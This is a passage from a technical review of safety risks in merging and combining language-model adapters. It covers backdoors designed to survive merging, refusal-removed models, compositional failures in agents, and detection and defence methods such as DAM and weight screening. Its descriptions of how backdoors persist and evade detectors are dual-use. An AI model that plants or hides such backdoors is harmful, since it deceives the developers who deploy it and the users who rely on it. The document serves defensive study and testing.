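Here α is the task adapter's share. All other layers keep the task adapter's update unchanged.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, a harmless task, raised its rate of harmful answers from 11.3% to 28.3%. The selective merge lowered the rate to 8.8% and preserved accuracy in mathematics, which was 78.5% compared with 78.2% before the merge. For Llama 2, the merge lowered the rate from 27.8% to 7.5%, still above the original model's 5.0%. Djuhera and colleagues found that linear merging was the most reliable rule. TIES worked for Llama 2 on mathematics but failed on medical questions and with the other three models.

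A merge that protects safety can still reduce a model's skill at its specialist task. *LED-Merging* (2025) uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most for each task and keeps conflicting updates apart. A coding model merged with a safety model in this way gave harmful answers to 14.75% of test prompts, compared with 61.25% for the coding model alone. A merge with a mathematics model had 52.4% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 79.0% for the mathematics model alone.

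Ma and colleagues tried to remove the harmful part of an update before merging. They compared each instruction-tuned model with a public copy from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse, and used the difference to define a set of safety directions. They then deleted the part of the partner model's update that lay along those directions. When Qwen was merged with an uncensored model, this reduced harmful answers from 46% to 18% without reducing performance in mathematics.

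That uncensored model was a favourable case because it came from the same procedure that defined the safety directions. Those directions accounted for 99% of its squared update. For another model, which had lost its refusals through fine-tuning, the share was only about 0.1%, no more than for a mathematics adapter. Merging this fine-tuned model into Qwen raised harmful answers from 20% to 47%, and the deletion lowered them only to 45%. A developer who screened updates by their overlap with known safety directions would have accepted this model's update as harmless.

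## What happens to backdoors when models are merged

Someone who merges a model containing a backdoor may see nothing wrong before or after the merge, because the behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger. Researchers therefore measure the *attack success rate*, the share of those inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. For a classifier, that output is usually a specific wrong label.

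In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) distinguish *backdoor succession*, where a backdoor in one contributed model still works in the merged model, from *backdoor transfer*, where it also affects tasks that came from clean models. Suppose a developer merges a clean travel adapter with a shopping adapter that praises one brand whenever it sees a nonsense word. Succession would mean that the word still distorts product comparisons in the merged model, and transfer that it also distorts hotel advice.

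### Succession and transfer in image models

Yang and colleagues merged six versions of the image model CLIP ViT-B/32, each fine-tuned for a different classification task. The two models for satellite images, EuroSAT and RESISC45, had backdoors. The other four were clean, including SVHN, which reads house numbers. The first three columns of figures show attack success, and the last shows accuracy on ordinary house-number images. Fisher merging, RegMean and AdaMerging use data to set how much each model contributes.

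| Merge rule | EuroSAT (backdoor) | RESISC45 (backdoor) | SVHN (clean) | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 100% | 98.4% | 36.2% | 96.3% |
| Plain averaging | 100% | 86.2% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 100% | 85.7% | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| TIES | 100% | 98.8% | 49.6% | 85.1% |
| Fisher merging | 94.6% | 24.5% | 62.2% | 78.4% |
| RegMean | 97.0% | 58.9% | 42.7% | 92.9% |
| AdaMerging, set layer by layer | 91.5% | 54.9% | 38.2% | 92.5% |

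The EuroSAT backdoor remained strong after merging under every merging rule. The RESISC45 backdoor varied much more, and Fisher merging brought its score below the 42.1% measured in a clean RESISC45 model. Clean models can score well above zero on this test because a trigger may mislead even a model not trained to respond to it. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites earlier work that found such "inherent triggers" in pretrained models.

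The evidence for transfer is weaker. Plain averaging raised attack success on house numbers from 36.2% to 73.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some weights serve every task, so a backdoor in those weights affects all tasks. But attack success rose most under the merging rules that also reduced ordinary accuracy the most, and a model that reads digits less well may be easier to mislead with any trigger.

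Two of their other merges, both with a clean EuroSAT model, also support this. Plain averaging raised attack success on EuroSAT from 24.4% to 85.6% when the models for handwritten digits and cars had backdoors, and to 83.5% when the models for house numbers and textures had them. The similar increases from unrelated backdoors suggest that merging itself made the satellite task fragile. Yang and colleagues compare their merged models with single clean models, so it is unclear how much attack success would have risen in a merge of six clean ones.

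*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports smaller increases from higher starting points. For one attack, average success on tasks other than the attacker's target rose from 55.6% in the individual models to 69.6% after merging. For another, it rose from 40.0% to 59.0%, so in both cases most of the final rate was already present before the merge.

### Backdoors made to survive merging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) found that merging often weakens ordinary backdoors. The study merged one backdoored image model with five clean ones for other tasks, also using CLIP ViT-B/32. It tested four existing attacks, which succeeded 89% to 100% of the time in the backdoored model before merging. After merging, three of them succeeded at most 8.4% of the time under any of five merge rules, and the fourth succeeded 3% to 28% of the time.

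These figures are far lower than those Yang and colleagues measured. One difference is that their attack was designed for this type of image model, while the four older attacks were more general. Ordinary backdoors, meaning those not designed with merging in mind, can therefore behave very differently in a merge.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a backdoor designed to survive merging. It succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on the attacker's own task, again under all five rules. It could also target another contributor's task. For example, a model contributed for recognising everyday objects could make the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs, even though the traffic-sign model was clean. These attacks succeeded 89% to nearly 100% of the time across target classes from five clean tasks. The ordinary attacks they tried this way succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

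This is much better evidence of an effect on other contributors' tasks than the rise in the house-number scores, because the ordinary attacks, which lacked the special design, had little effect. The merged model's average accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a fully clean merge's, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, found a similar contrast in language models. They trained LoRA versions of Llama-3-8B on three classification tasks and merged one backdoored model with two clean ones. The backdoor made the model reply with the same fixed word on every task. Merging cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% on all three tasks, under each of four merge rules. A backdoor designed to survive merging still succeeded 100% of the time under task arithmetic and 92% to 97% of the time under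 the other three rules. It worked about as well on the clean models' tasks as on the attacker's.

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about 3 percentage points compared with a clean merge. Yuan and colleagues also report that the backdoor survived merging with other people's published models, and that three existing defences did not stop it. The fixed reply is easy to count, but it is a simple behaviour that fits any task equally well, so the experiment does not show whether something more complex, such as subtly bad advice, would spread as completely.

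### LoRA adapters combined with clean ones

*LoBAM* (Yin et al., 2025) reports that attacks on merged models become much less effective when the attacker trains the malicious model with LoRA instead of changing all its weights. It also shows that an attack can overcome this weakness.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, tested ordinary backdoors in adapters for Llama-2-7B. A revised version appeared as *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). In the 2024 version, the researchers combined a mathematics adapter with a coding adapter, only one of which had a backdoor. One backdoor inserted the word "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. Another made answers about a politician more negative. A second model scored how positive those answers were, from 0 to 100.

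| Adapter with the backdoor | "Amazon" inserted, alone | "Amazon" inserted, combined | Positivity, alone | Positivity, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| Coding | 85% | 55% | 29.7 | 60.0 |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 73.1 to 76.2 | 78.3 |

Merging with one clean adapter weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. The combined model kept 86% of the insertion rate with the mathematics adapter and 65% with the coding adapter. For the negative answers, the drop in positivity caused by the backdoor shrank to 74% of its original size with the mathematics adapter and 42% with the coding adapter.

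Both adapters kept their full strength in the merge, so this did not test dilution. Liu and colleagues also summed the A and B matrices separately. This shortcut introduces extra terms, which may have helped weaken or preserve the backdoors. Summing the full updates would give a clearer measurement.

### Merging as a way to remove backdoors

Since merging can weaken a backdoor, a developer could use it as a defence. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this by averaging the weights of models that all classify the sentiment of reviews. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on film reviews and gave it one of five ordinary backdoors. They then merged it with clean models, models that had the other four backdoors, or both. The table shows attack success averaged over the five backdoors.

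| Merged with | Share of each backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 95.0% |
| One clean model trained on the same reviews | 1/2 | 51.3% |
| One clean model trained on other reviews | 1/2 | 55.7% to 87.4% |
| Two clean models trained on other reviews | 1/3 | 30.9% to 48.6% |
| Three clean models trained on other reviews | 1/4 | 25.6% |
| Four models with different backdoors | 1/5 | 25.5% |
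| The same four and one clean model | 1/6 | 23.1% |

A clean model scored 18.4% on the same test, because it mislabels some reviews that contain triggers. After subtracting this baseline, an equal merge with one clean model kept 43% of the backdoors' effect, and the merge of six models kept only 6%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. Merging also worked without clean models, since the backdoors largely cancelled one another when five models with different backdoors were merged.

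The method also worked with rank-8 LoRA adapters. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, merging six models reduced average attack success on film reviews from about 95% to 17%. In an experiment closer to what a developer would do with downloaded models, Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model with pairs of sentiment models from Hugging Face whose training data they did not know. Attack success fell substantially across the 28 possible pairs.

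A developer can also train an adapter to counteract a backdoor. Liu and colleagues trained one on harmless examples that contained the trigger and merged it with the backdoored mathematics adapter. The rate of "Amazon" insertions fell from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the number of harmless examples reduced the backdoor further but did not eliminate it. The defender must already know the trigger to use this method, and could often filter it out of the input instead.

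### Why merging removes some backdoors and not others

The most important difference is whether the attacker designed the backdoor to survive merging. The five backdoors that Arora and colleagues removed were ordinary ones, not designed to survive it. Their results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, who also saw ordinary backdoors fade. But the results give no reason to trust merging as a defence against an attacker who expects it.

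The backdoored model's weight in the merge also matters, and only some merge rules reduce it as more models are added. Plain averaging gives each of n models a weight of 1/n. The form of task arithmetic that Zhang and colleagues used gives every update a weight of 0.3, however many there are. Under that rule, their backdoor's success on the attacker's own task fell from 100% in a merge of two models to 92.5% in a merge of eight, and its success on another contributor's task fell from 97.2% to 93.8%. Adding clean models is therefore a poor defence against such a backdoor when the backdoored model's weight stays the same.

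Giving a backdoored model a small weight in a merge does not always remove the backdoor, even if nobody designed it for merging. In Yang and colleagues' plain average of six models, each update had a weight of one sixth, yet the EuroSAT backdoor still worked every time. Arora and colleagues' backdoors almost disappeared at the same weight, but the models they merged all did the same task, which they list as a requirement of their method. A clean sentiment model has learned to label a negative review correctly whatever words surround it, so it counteracts a backdoor that changes the label. A model trained on cars has learned nothing about satellite images, so it does not counteract the EuroSAT backdoor in this way.

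Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a second, clean model for each task that had a backdoored one. With two backdoored models, attack success across the six tasks averaged 29.5%, compared with 53.8% when they merged the original models by plain averaging. Accuracy also rose from 71% to 84%, so the two merges may differ in more than the extra models. The result still supports using a clean model for the same task, but a developer merging a mathematics adapter with a translation adapter usually has only one of each.

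Training time also affects how well a backdoor survives merging. Arora and colleagues merged clean and backdoored models that had each trained for three, six or nine passes through the data. The attack was most successful, at 67.3%, when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes and the clean one for only three. Its success varied much less in larger merges with mixed training times.

The choice of merge rule had little effect in Arora and colleagues' main experiment, where the attack success rate was 23.1% after plain averaging, 23.5% after Fisher merging and 22.8% after TIES. When the partner models had been trained on other reviews, TIES removed backdoors less well than averaging. TIES also preserved the satellite backdoors more than averaging in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, however, TIES removed more of the broad misalignment than linear merging.

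### Why a trigger might resist dilution

Broad misalignment almost vanished in an equal merge with a harmless adapter. There is reason to expect a triggered behaviour to survive merging better, because backdoor training can make the response to the trigger much stronger than it needs to be, and because the clean adapters it is merged with may have learned nothing that counteracts it.

Let m be how strongly the full update pushes the model towards the behaviour, p how strongly a clean partner pushes against it, and c the total push needed for the behaviour to appear. If the partners have a combined share of λ, the behaviour appears when

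(1−λ)m − λp > c

If c = 1 and the partners do not oppose the behaviour (p = 0), a broad trait with m = 1.5 disappears once the partners' share reaches one third, while a backdoor with m = 10 lasts until their share reaches 90%. The backdoor would therefore survive an average of six models. If the partners oppose it with p = 2, the total push in that average is 10/6 − 10/6 = 0 and the backdoor disappears.

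Zhang and colleagues tested parts of this explanation by varying the weight of a backdoored image model and plotting how the merged model represented images with the trigger. At full weight, these images formed a compact cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class. As the weight fell, they spread out according to their real content. This confirms that the mixing weight matters, but also shows that ordinary backdoors can fade.

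The longer-lasting backdoors in Arora and colleagues' training experiment fit the idea of a stronger push, but longer training probably also made the whole update larger, and the researchers did not match update sizes. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between updates for different image tasks, and therefore assume that clean partner updates interfere little with the backdoor. The low similarity is only weak evidence for this. The small decline from two to eight merged models is more direct evidence, but it comes from a backdoor designed to survive merging.

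Liu and colleagues found evidence that a backdoor can be separate from the skill it accompanies. When they removed the part of the backdoored mathematics adapter that changes the feed-forward layers, insertions of "Amazon" fell from 92.5% to 35%, but the adapter's mathematics score did not fall. A merge could similarly damage either the backdoor or the skill without damaging the other.

None of these experiments compares a triggered behaviour with a broad trait in the same model. In the closest available comparison, ordinary backdoors kept 43% in an equal merge of two BERT models, while 1% or less of broad misalignment remained in Zhou and Rodolà's equal merges. The backdoors survived better, but the models and tests were very different. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary backdoor in Llama-3-8B disappeared when merged with two clean partners, so a trigger alone does not guarantee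 that a behaviour will resist dilution. Triggers that careless training creates by accident, such as those left by inoculation prompts, may also be easy to dilute because nobody designed them to survive, but these experiments did not include any.

### Removing part of each update

Developers often have no second model for the same task and do not know which model has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues designed a defence for this situation, called Defense-Aware Merging, or DAM. It looks for a *subspace* of the updates, in this case a set of entries that is useful to the merged model and does not seem to carry a backdoor. A mask M marks the entries to keep, and the merged weights are

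W + Σ λᵢ(M ⊙ ΔWᵢ)

Wherever the mask is zero, the merged model keeps the pretrained weight.

Because the defender does not know the trigger, DAM creates a substitute, a small change to the images of each task that is meant to affect the model as a trigger would. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

L = L_clean + αL_changed

The first term estimates performance on ordinary images and the second on images with the substitute trigger. A larger α gives more weight to safety. DAM needs images from each task but no labels, so both terms measure the model's confidence in its predictions, and a confident wrong answer also scores well. The method assumes that the pretrained model has no backdoor.

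When two of the six merged models were backdoored, DAM reduced attack success on the satellite tasks to 64.5%, from 70.8% under the most accurate merge rule without a defence. With four backdoored models, the rate on their tasks fell from 44.5% to 34.0%. Average accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points in both cases. Merging took 35 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 44 to 49 minutes for methods that repair the model after merging.

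The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. In the merge with two backdoored models, accuracy on cars fell from 75.0% to 69.3%. The EuroSAT backdoor still worked on 85.6% of triggered images, and attack success on the clean house-number task rose slightly, from 44.7% to 47.1%. DAM weakens backdoors with a small average loss of accuracy, but it does not make the merged model safe to use when someone may know the trigger.

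Yang and colleagues also report that DAM withstands the attack from *BadMerging*, because adding that attack raised average attack success by only about one percentage point. However, that average covers all six tasks and was already about 36%, so success on the task the attacker targeted could have risen much more.

Another defence, IBVS, reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points in the experiments in *From Parameters to Feature Space* and still left 64.2% attack success on the target task. The same paper introduces LFPM and reports that it weakens backdoors without sacrificing accuracy. For image generators, *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) points out that existing defences examine a single suspect model and cannot tell which of several unverified models introduced the risk into a merge.

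## What testing each adapter alone can guarantee

A developer who has tested 20 adapters one at a time would like to use them in any combination without testing again. Whether the earlier results still apply depends on how the developer combines the adapters.

### The modular safety guarantee

Let S be a fixed safety test, made up of a set of prompts, a way of scoring the replies and a pass mark, such as at most 5% harmful answers. The *modular safety guarantee* is the claim that if every part passes S, every combination passes S:

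if W + ΔWᵢ passes S for every i, then W + Σ λᵢΔWᵢ passes S for every permitted choice of weights λᵢ

Each adapter has its own weight λᵢ. The weights are all 1 in a plain sum and add up to 1 in an interpolation. The guarantee covers only what S measures. If S contains no medical questions, every adapter and every combination could pass even if one of them gives dangerous medical advice.

Switching satisfies the guarantee because one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the model that answers a request is always one the developer has tested. This holds only if the frozen base model, adapter strength, numerical precision and system prompt are the same as in the test. If a service switches adapters mid-conversation, the second adapter's input includes replies generated with the first, so S should include such conversations.

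Even when adapters' effects add up perfectly, passing a test alone does not guarantee that they will pass when added or merged. Suppose the base model never gives harmful answers and each adapter raises the rate by one percentage point. Each adapter alone passes a 5% limit, but six added at full strength reach 6% and fail. An interpolation would pass in this example because it averages the effects, but real merges do not always behave like averages. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, one merge of three models gave fewer safe answers than the worst of the three. A bound on leakage could in principle restore the guarantee, but the known bounds require assumptions that real adapters rarely meet.

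*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof for a related case, in which agents pool their capabilities. If a forbidden goal requires both capability A and capability B, an agent with only A and an agent with only B cannot reach it separately, but they can together. This counterexample, which the paper calls intentionally minimal, shows that checking the parts cannot guarantee safety in general. It does not rule out a guarantee for particular systems with extra restrictions, or show how often adapters fail in this way. Such failures can also be deliberate. In *From Purity to Peril* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues built models that each looked harmless but produced a backdoored model when merged.

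### How many combinations there are

Twenty adapters form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Each adapter can be in or out of a combination, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty combinations, including the 20 single adapters.

| Use of 20 adapters | Do the single-adapter results carry over? | Models to test |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between them | Yes | 20 |
| One fixed merge | No | 1 |
| Any two at full strength | No | 190 |
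| Any subset at full strength | No | 1,048,575 |
| Routing with variable weights | No | No fixed number |

If one test takes ten minutes, testing every adapter alone takes a little over three hours, testing every pair takes about 32 hours, and testing every subset takes about 20 years. These times don't include varying the mixing weights. Testing each pair at nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, requires testing 1,710 models, and each additional merge rule adds another 1,710.

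Testing only the pairs would save most of this work, but it can miss failures that need three adapters. If a unit in the network switches on above 1 and three adapters each add 0.4, any two add up to 0.8 and leave it off, but all three add up to 1.2 and switch it on.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, found failures of this kind in AI agents. They kept the language model fixed and updated the components around it, such as its memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account that the group may use. Either update alone is harmless, but together they let Bob use the account.

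The researchers compared an agent with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe and still did its tasks both without the updates and with each one alone. Of these 1,411 pairs, 43 were unsafe in combination, although no attacker had designed the updates. Of 716 triples in which every single update and every pair was safe, 18 were unsafe. The failure rate for pairs was 14% on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, so it depends heavily on the tasks. Because these updates are text and programs rather than changes to a model's weights, the rates can't be applied to adapters.

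A developer who publishes one fixed merge can test that model and ignore most of these counts. The counts matter for a service that lets users or a router choose adapters. It could offer a short list of tested combinations, or test a new one when somebody first requests it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for agents, with a monitor that checks an interaction only when the agent is about to act on it. The monitor had to check 20% to 34% of candidate actions, and the remaining failure rate was at most 1.27%.

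### Modules that work together

Separately trained parts do not always interfere with one another. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added four modules to a 7-billion-parameter model, one each for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Each module is a full set of feed-forward layers, much larger than a LoRA adapter. The joined model keeps the original feed-forward layers as a fifth module, and a small router, trained last, sets how much each module contributes for each token.

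The usual alternative is to train one model on all the subjects in stages. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code then follows the safety training and can weaken its effects. With separate modules, the later training does not change the safety module, but it does change some layers that the modules share, such as attention. The researchers average those layers when they join the modules.

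The table gives average benchmark scores out of 100. Mid-training is extra pretraining on a subject, before the model learns to follow instructions.

| Model | Safety | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Original model with the safety module only | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| All modules joined | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| One model retrained on everything, without mid-training | 92.8 | 47.8 |
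| One model retrained on everything, with mid-training | 90.4 | 50.5 |
| Separate models averaged, without mid-training | 78.5 | 36.9 |
| Separate models averaged, with mid-training | 9.1 | 6.5 |

Joining the modules lowered the safety score by only 0.6 points. The joined model scored 1.2 and 3.6 points higher on safety than the two retrained models, which is consistent with later training eroding safety, although the differences are modest. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code module with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and the safety score fell by only 0.3.

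The last row shows that separate training alone does not make parts compatible. Averaging the weights of separately trained models after mid-training produced an almost useless model. Even in the successful design, the safety score depended on the routing, falling to 86.5 when the router used only one module per token. The evidence that the joined model is safe comes from testing the joined model, so it supports modular training but not the modular safety guarantee.

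A different approach is to train each adapter to do almost nothing outside its own subject. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) does this for adapters that change how a model handles one sensitive subject for authorised professionals. On prompts about anything else, training penalises any difference between the adapted layer's output and the original layer's. A pirate adapter trained this way would also be trained on invoices, and would learn to change almost nothing about how the model handles them.

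If every adapter meets this condition, a prompt x₁ from the first adapter's subject gives

Wx₁ + ΔW₁x₁ + ΔW₂x₁ ≈ Wx₁ + ΔW₁x₁

and the sum behaves almost like the first adapter alone. Gradient routing aims at a similar separation.

When researchers summed two adapters, the model's refusal rate fell to 6.6% and 12.2% in the two intended subjects, while its behaviour in the other subjects stayed close to the original. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed little in most tests.

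However, the separation depends on which subjects the training data cover. When the researchers left a closely related subject out of the training data, the adapter's effect leaked into it, though distant subjects were mostly unaffected. In another test, an adapter for chemistry also lowered the refusal rate on biology questions from 93.3% to 75.2%. If several adapters leak slightly into the same subject, their effects could add up when the adapters are summed.

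Under this approach, each adapter must pass S, as usual, and also leave the base model's behaviour unchanged outside its subject. A developer with 20 adapters for 20 subjects could check this with 400 tests, one for each adapter on each subject, instead of testing more than a million combinations. But an adapter that changes almost nothing outside its subject still changes something, and when adapters are summed, the second may receive internal activity that the first has already altered. The checks can therefore identify promising combinations, but the developer still has to test the one that users will get.

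### Adapters made for another base model

All these arguments assume that the adapter belongs to the base model in use. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that public adapters often fail this condition. Their audit checks that the base model named in the adapter's configuration file exactly matches the intended one, including the version, and that the norm of the whole update exceeds 1.

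Of 80 adapters sampled at random from Hugging Face search results, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, only 6 passed, all of them for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded properly, 41 (66%) named a different base model and 11 (18%) had near-zero updates. The sample shows that search results are a poor guide to compatibility. One adapter's public page listed it for Llama 3.1, while its configuration file named Llama 3. Many of the mismatched adapters would work on their own base, such as an earlier version of Mistral, so the sample does not show that most public adapters are defective.

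Aharon and colleagues then added this adapter, and another whose update was almost zero, to a merge of four adapters that had passed the audit, with all the adapters at full strength.

| Merged into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four audited adapters | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| The same four and the near-zero adapter | 61.2% | 47.6% |
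| The same four and the adapter for Llama 3 | 38.1% | 40.9% |

The near-zero adapter made almost no difference, while the mismatched one did severe damage. The researchers attribute the damage to the base mismatch, but the adapter's update also had a norm of about 46, compared with at most 17 for the other four. An update that large might have done damage even on the right base, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Strength does matter, since the four audited adapters at half strength kept mathematics at 70.5% and programming at 56.1%.

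A quick behavioural test did not reveal the mismatch. On ten short prompts, the adapter for Llama 3 changed the model's next-token predictions less than the audited mathematics adapter did. The damage appeared only on the full benchmarks, so testing a few sample replies cannot replace checking the base version.

The faults that cause these losses of ability can also invalidate a safety test. If an adapter passes on Llama 3, that does not show that it would pass on Llama 3.1. A near-zero adapter barely changes the base model, so it will pass any test that the base model passes, but that result is no evidence about a repaired version that its author might upload later. Aharon and colleagues also warn that a harmful adapter, including one with a backdoor, can pass both of their checks.

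### Merged weights can give different answers

Even one adapter on the correct base can behave differently after merging. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained adapters that make models less swayed by hints such as "I believe the answer is B", and compared each adapter running separately with the same adapter merged into the base weights.

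Before looking at the results, they set a rule for treating the two versions as equivalent. The answers had to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts, and three summary rates could differ by at most two percentage points each. Only 3 of 51 trained checkpoints met the rule. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so about one answer in 13 changed in the worst case.

In exact arithmetic, the two versions would be identical. Gupta and colleagues suggest that rounding explains at least the largest differences. They stored the merged weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. If a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the merged weight rounds back to 1 and the change disappears. When the adapter runs separately, the computer stores the 0.003 as its own number, so the change isn't lost.

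Most summary rates changed little because many individual changes cancelled out. But merging consistently weakened the effect of one training method, whose updates were small and spread over many weights. In Gemma-2-2B, models trained with this method followed misleading hints of unfamiliar types 5.9 percentage points more often after merging. An adapter that adds a safety behaviour could lose some of its effect in the same way, so testing it separately does not guarantee that the merged file will behave the same.

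### Screening adapters by their weights

Running a model on thousands of prompts is slow, and the prompts may never include a backdoor's trigger. Some researchers therefore look for signs of harmful training in the weight update. They often use its singular values, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its independent directions.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To make the harmful ones, Paul reversed the preferences in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A simple classifier perfectly separated the harmful adapters from healthy ones. It also distinguished adapters trained against harmlessness from those trained against helpfulness.

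This evidence is weaker than it seems. The healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, and none came from DPO with the preferences the right way round, so the classifier may partly have detected the training method instead of the harm. Each test group also had only two to five adapters.

The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a third method, which writes a direction from the model's internal activity directly into the weights. It rated all of them less suspicious than every DPO adapter. But those adapters also left the model unable to write coherent text, so they don't represent working harmful adapters well. Paul concludes that a screening tool needs separate calibration for each training method. The study did not include adapters with mixed objectives, which would be the closest comparison to a merge.

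Backdoor detectors also succeed when the test adapters resemble those they were trained on. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used 20 statistics from one layer to classify all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models. Their detector was trained on adapters with the same rank and the same two types of trigger as the test adapters, and the researchers assume an attacker who does not try to evade it.

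*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation in a set of rank-16 adapters, using little more than the size of their updates. In Paul's experiments, however, size mainly reflected how long an adapter had trained rather than what it had learned, so a size limit that works for one training recipe could easily fail for another.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. It tried to detect a backdoor that makes generated code contact the wrong web host. A script listed the words each weight change affected most, and a language model judged from that page whether the change was suspicious. When training had changed all the weights of a small model's layers, the method caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When the backdoor was trained into a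 LoRA adapter instead, the method caught none of the 48 cases.

Bulut also tried a test that runs the model but needs little computation. A script gave the base model and the adapted model six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the adapter had made more likely. From these lists, the same language model detected 41 of the 48 adapters, although none of the tasks contained the trigger. The experiment covered one main kind of backdoor in a model with only 270 million parameters, and the tasks resembled those that the backdoor targeted. Even so, the result is a good reason to run the model when possible rather than rely on weights alone.

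Screening helps decide which of many downloaded adapters to examine first. It cannot show that a combination is safe, because each screen covers only one adapter's update and the merged model contains the sum of several.

### A test procedure for combinations

The developer should first check that each adapter lists the exact version of the base model, that its update is not close to zero, and that its rank and scaling are as expected. If the adapter's author can supply the training data and any inoculation prompt, the developer should keep them, because they help identify the prompts most likely to bring back a hidden trait.

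The next step is to build the exact model that users will receive, with the final adapters, merge rule, mixing weights, numerical precision and system prompt. If the service will use a merged file, the developer should test that file, not just the separate adapters. If a router chooses the adapters, the developer can limit the combinations it may select, or at least test those it selects most often and those with extreme weights. Testing the base model and each adapter alone also helps to locate the cause of a problem, but the decision to release a combination should depend only on the results for that combination.

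The prompts should include general questions, but these are not enough, because broad misalignment can fade in a merge while narrow harm remains. The developer should therefore also ask about every subject an adapter was trained on, and about neighbouring subjects. The developer should also check whether each adapter's habits appear in the other adapters' tasks, for example by asking the model that contains the pirate adapter for invoices. If an adapter's training data is unknown, comparing its outputs with the base model's on ordinary tasks may reveal a subject worth testing.

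A separate set of tests should cover related prompts that imitate the format, system prompts and personas of the training data, including versions that forbid the unwanted behaviour. Small changes in layout can matter. Gupta and colleagues always placed the hint before the question in training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, two of their four methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

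The number of prompts determines what a clean result can rule out. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the highest harmful rate p that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred clean answers therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but only for prompts of the kind tested. The developer therefore needs a separate sample for each subject and type of related prompt. No sample of this kind rules out a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so adapters from untrusted sources remain a risk even after a clean test.

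The developer should record the result with the adapters, settings and prompts that produced it, and repeat the tests after changing any adapter, mixing weight, merge rule or numerical format.
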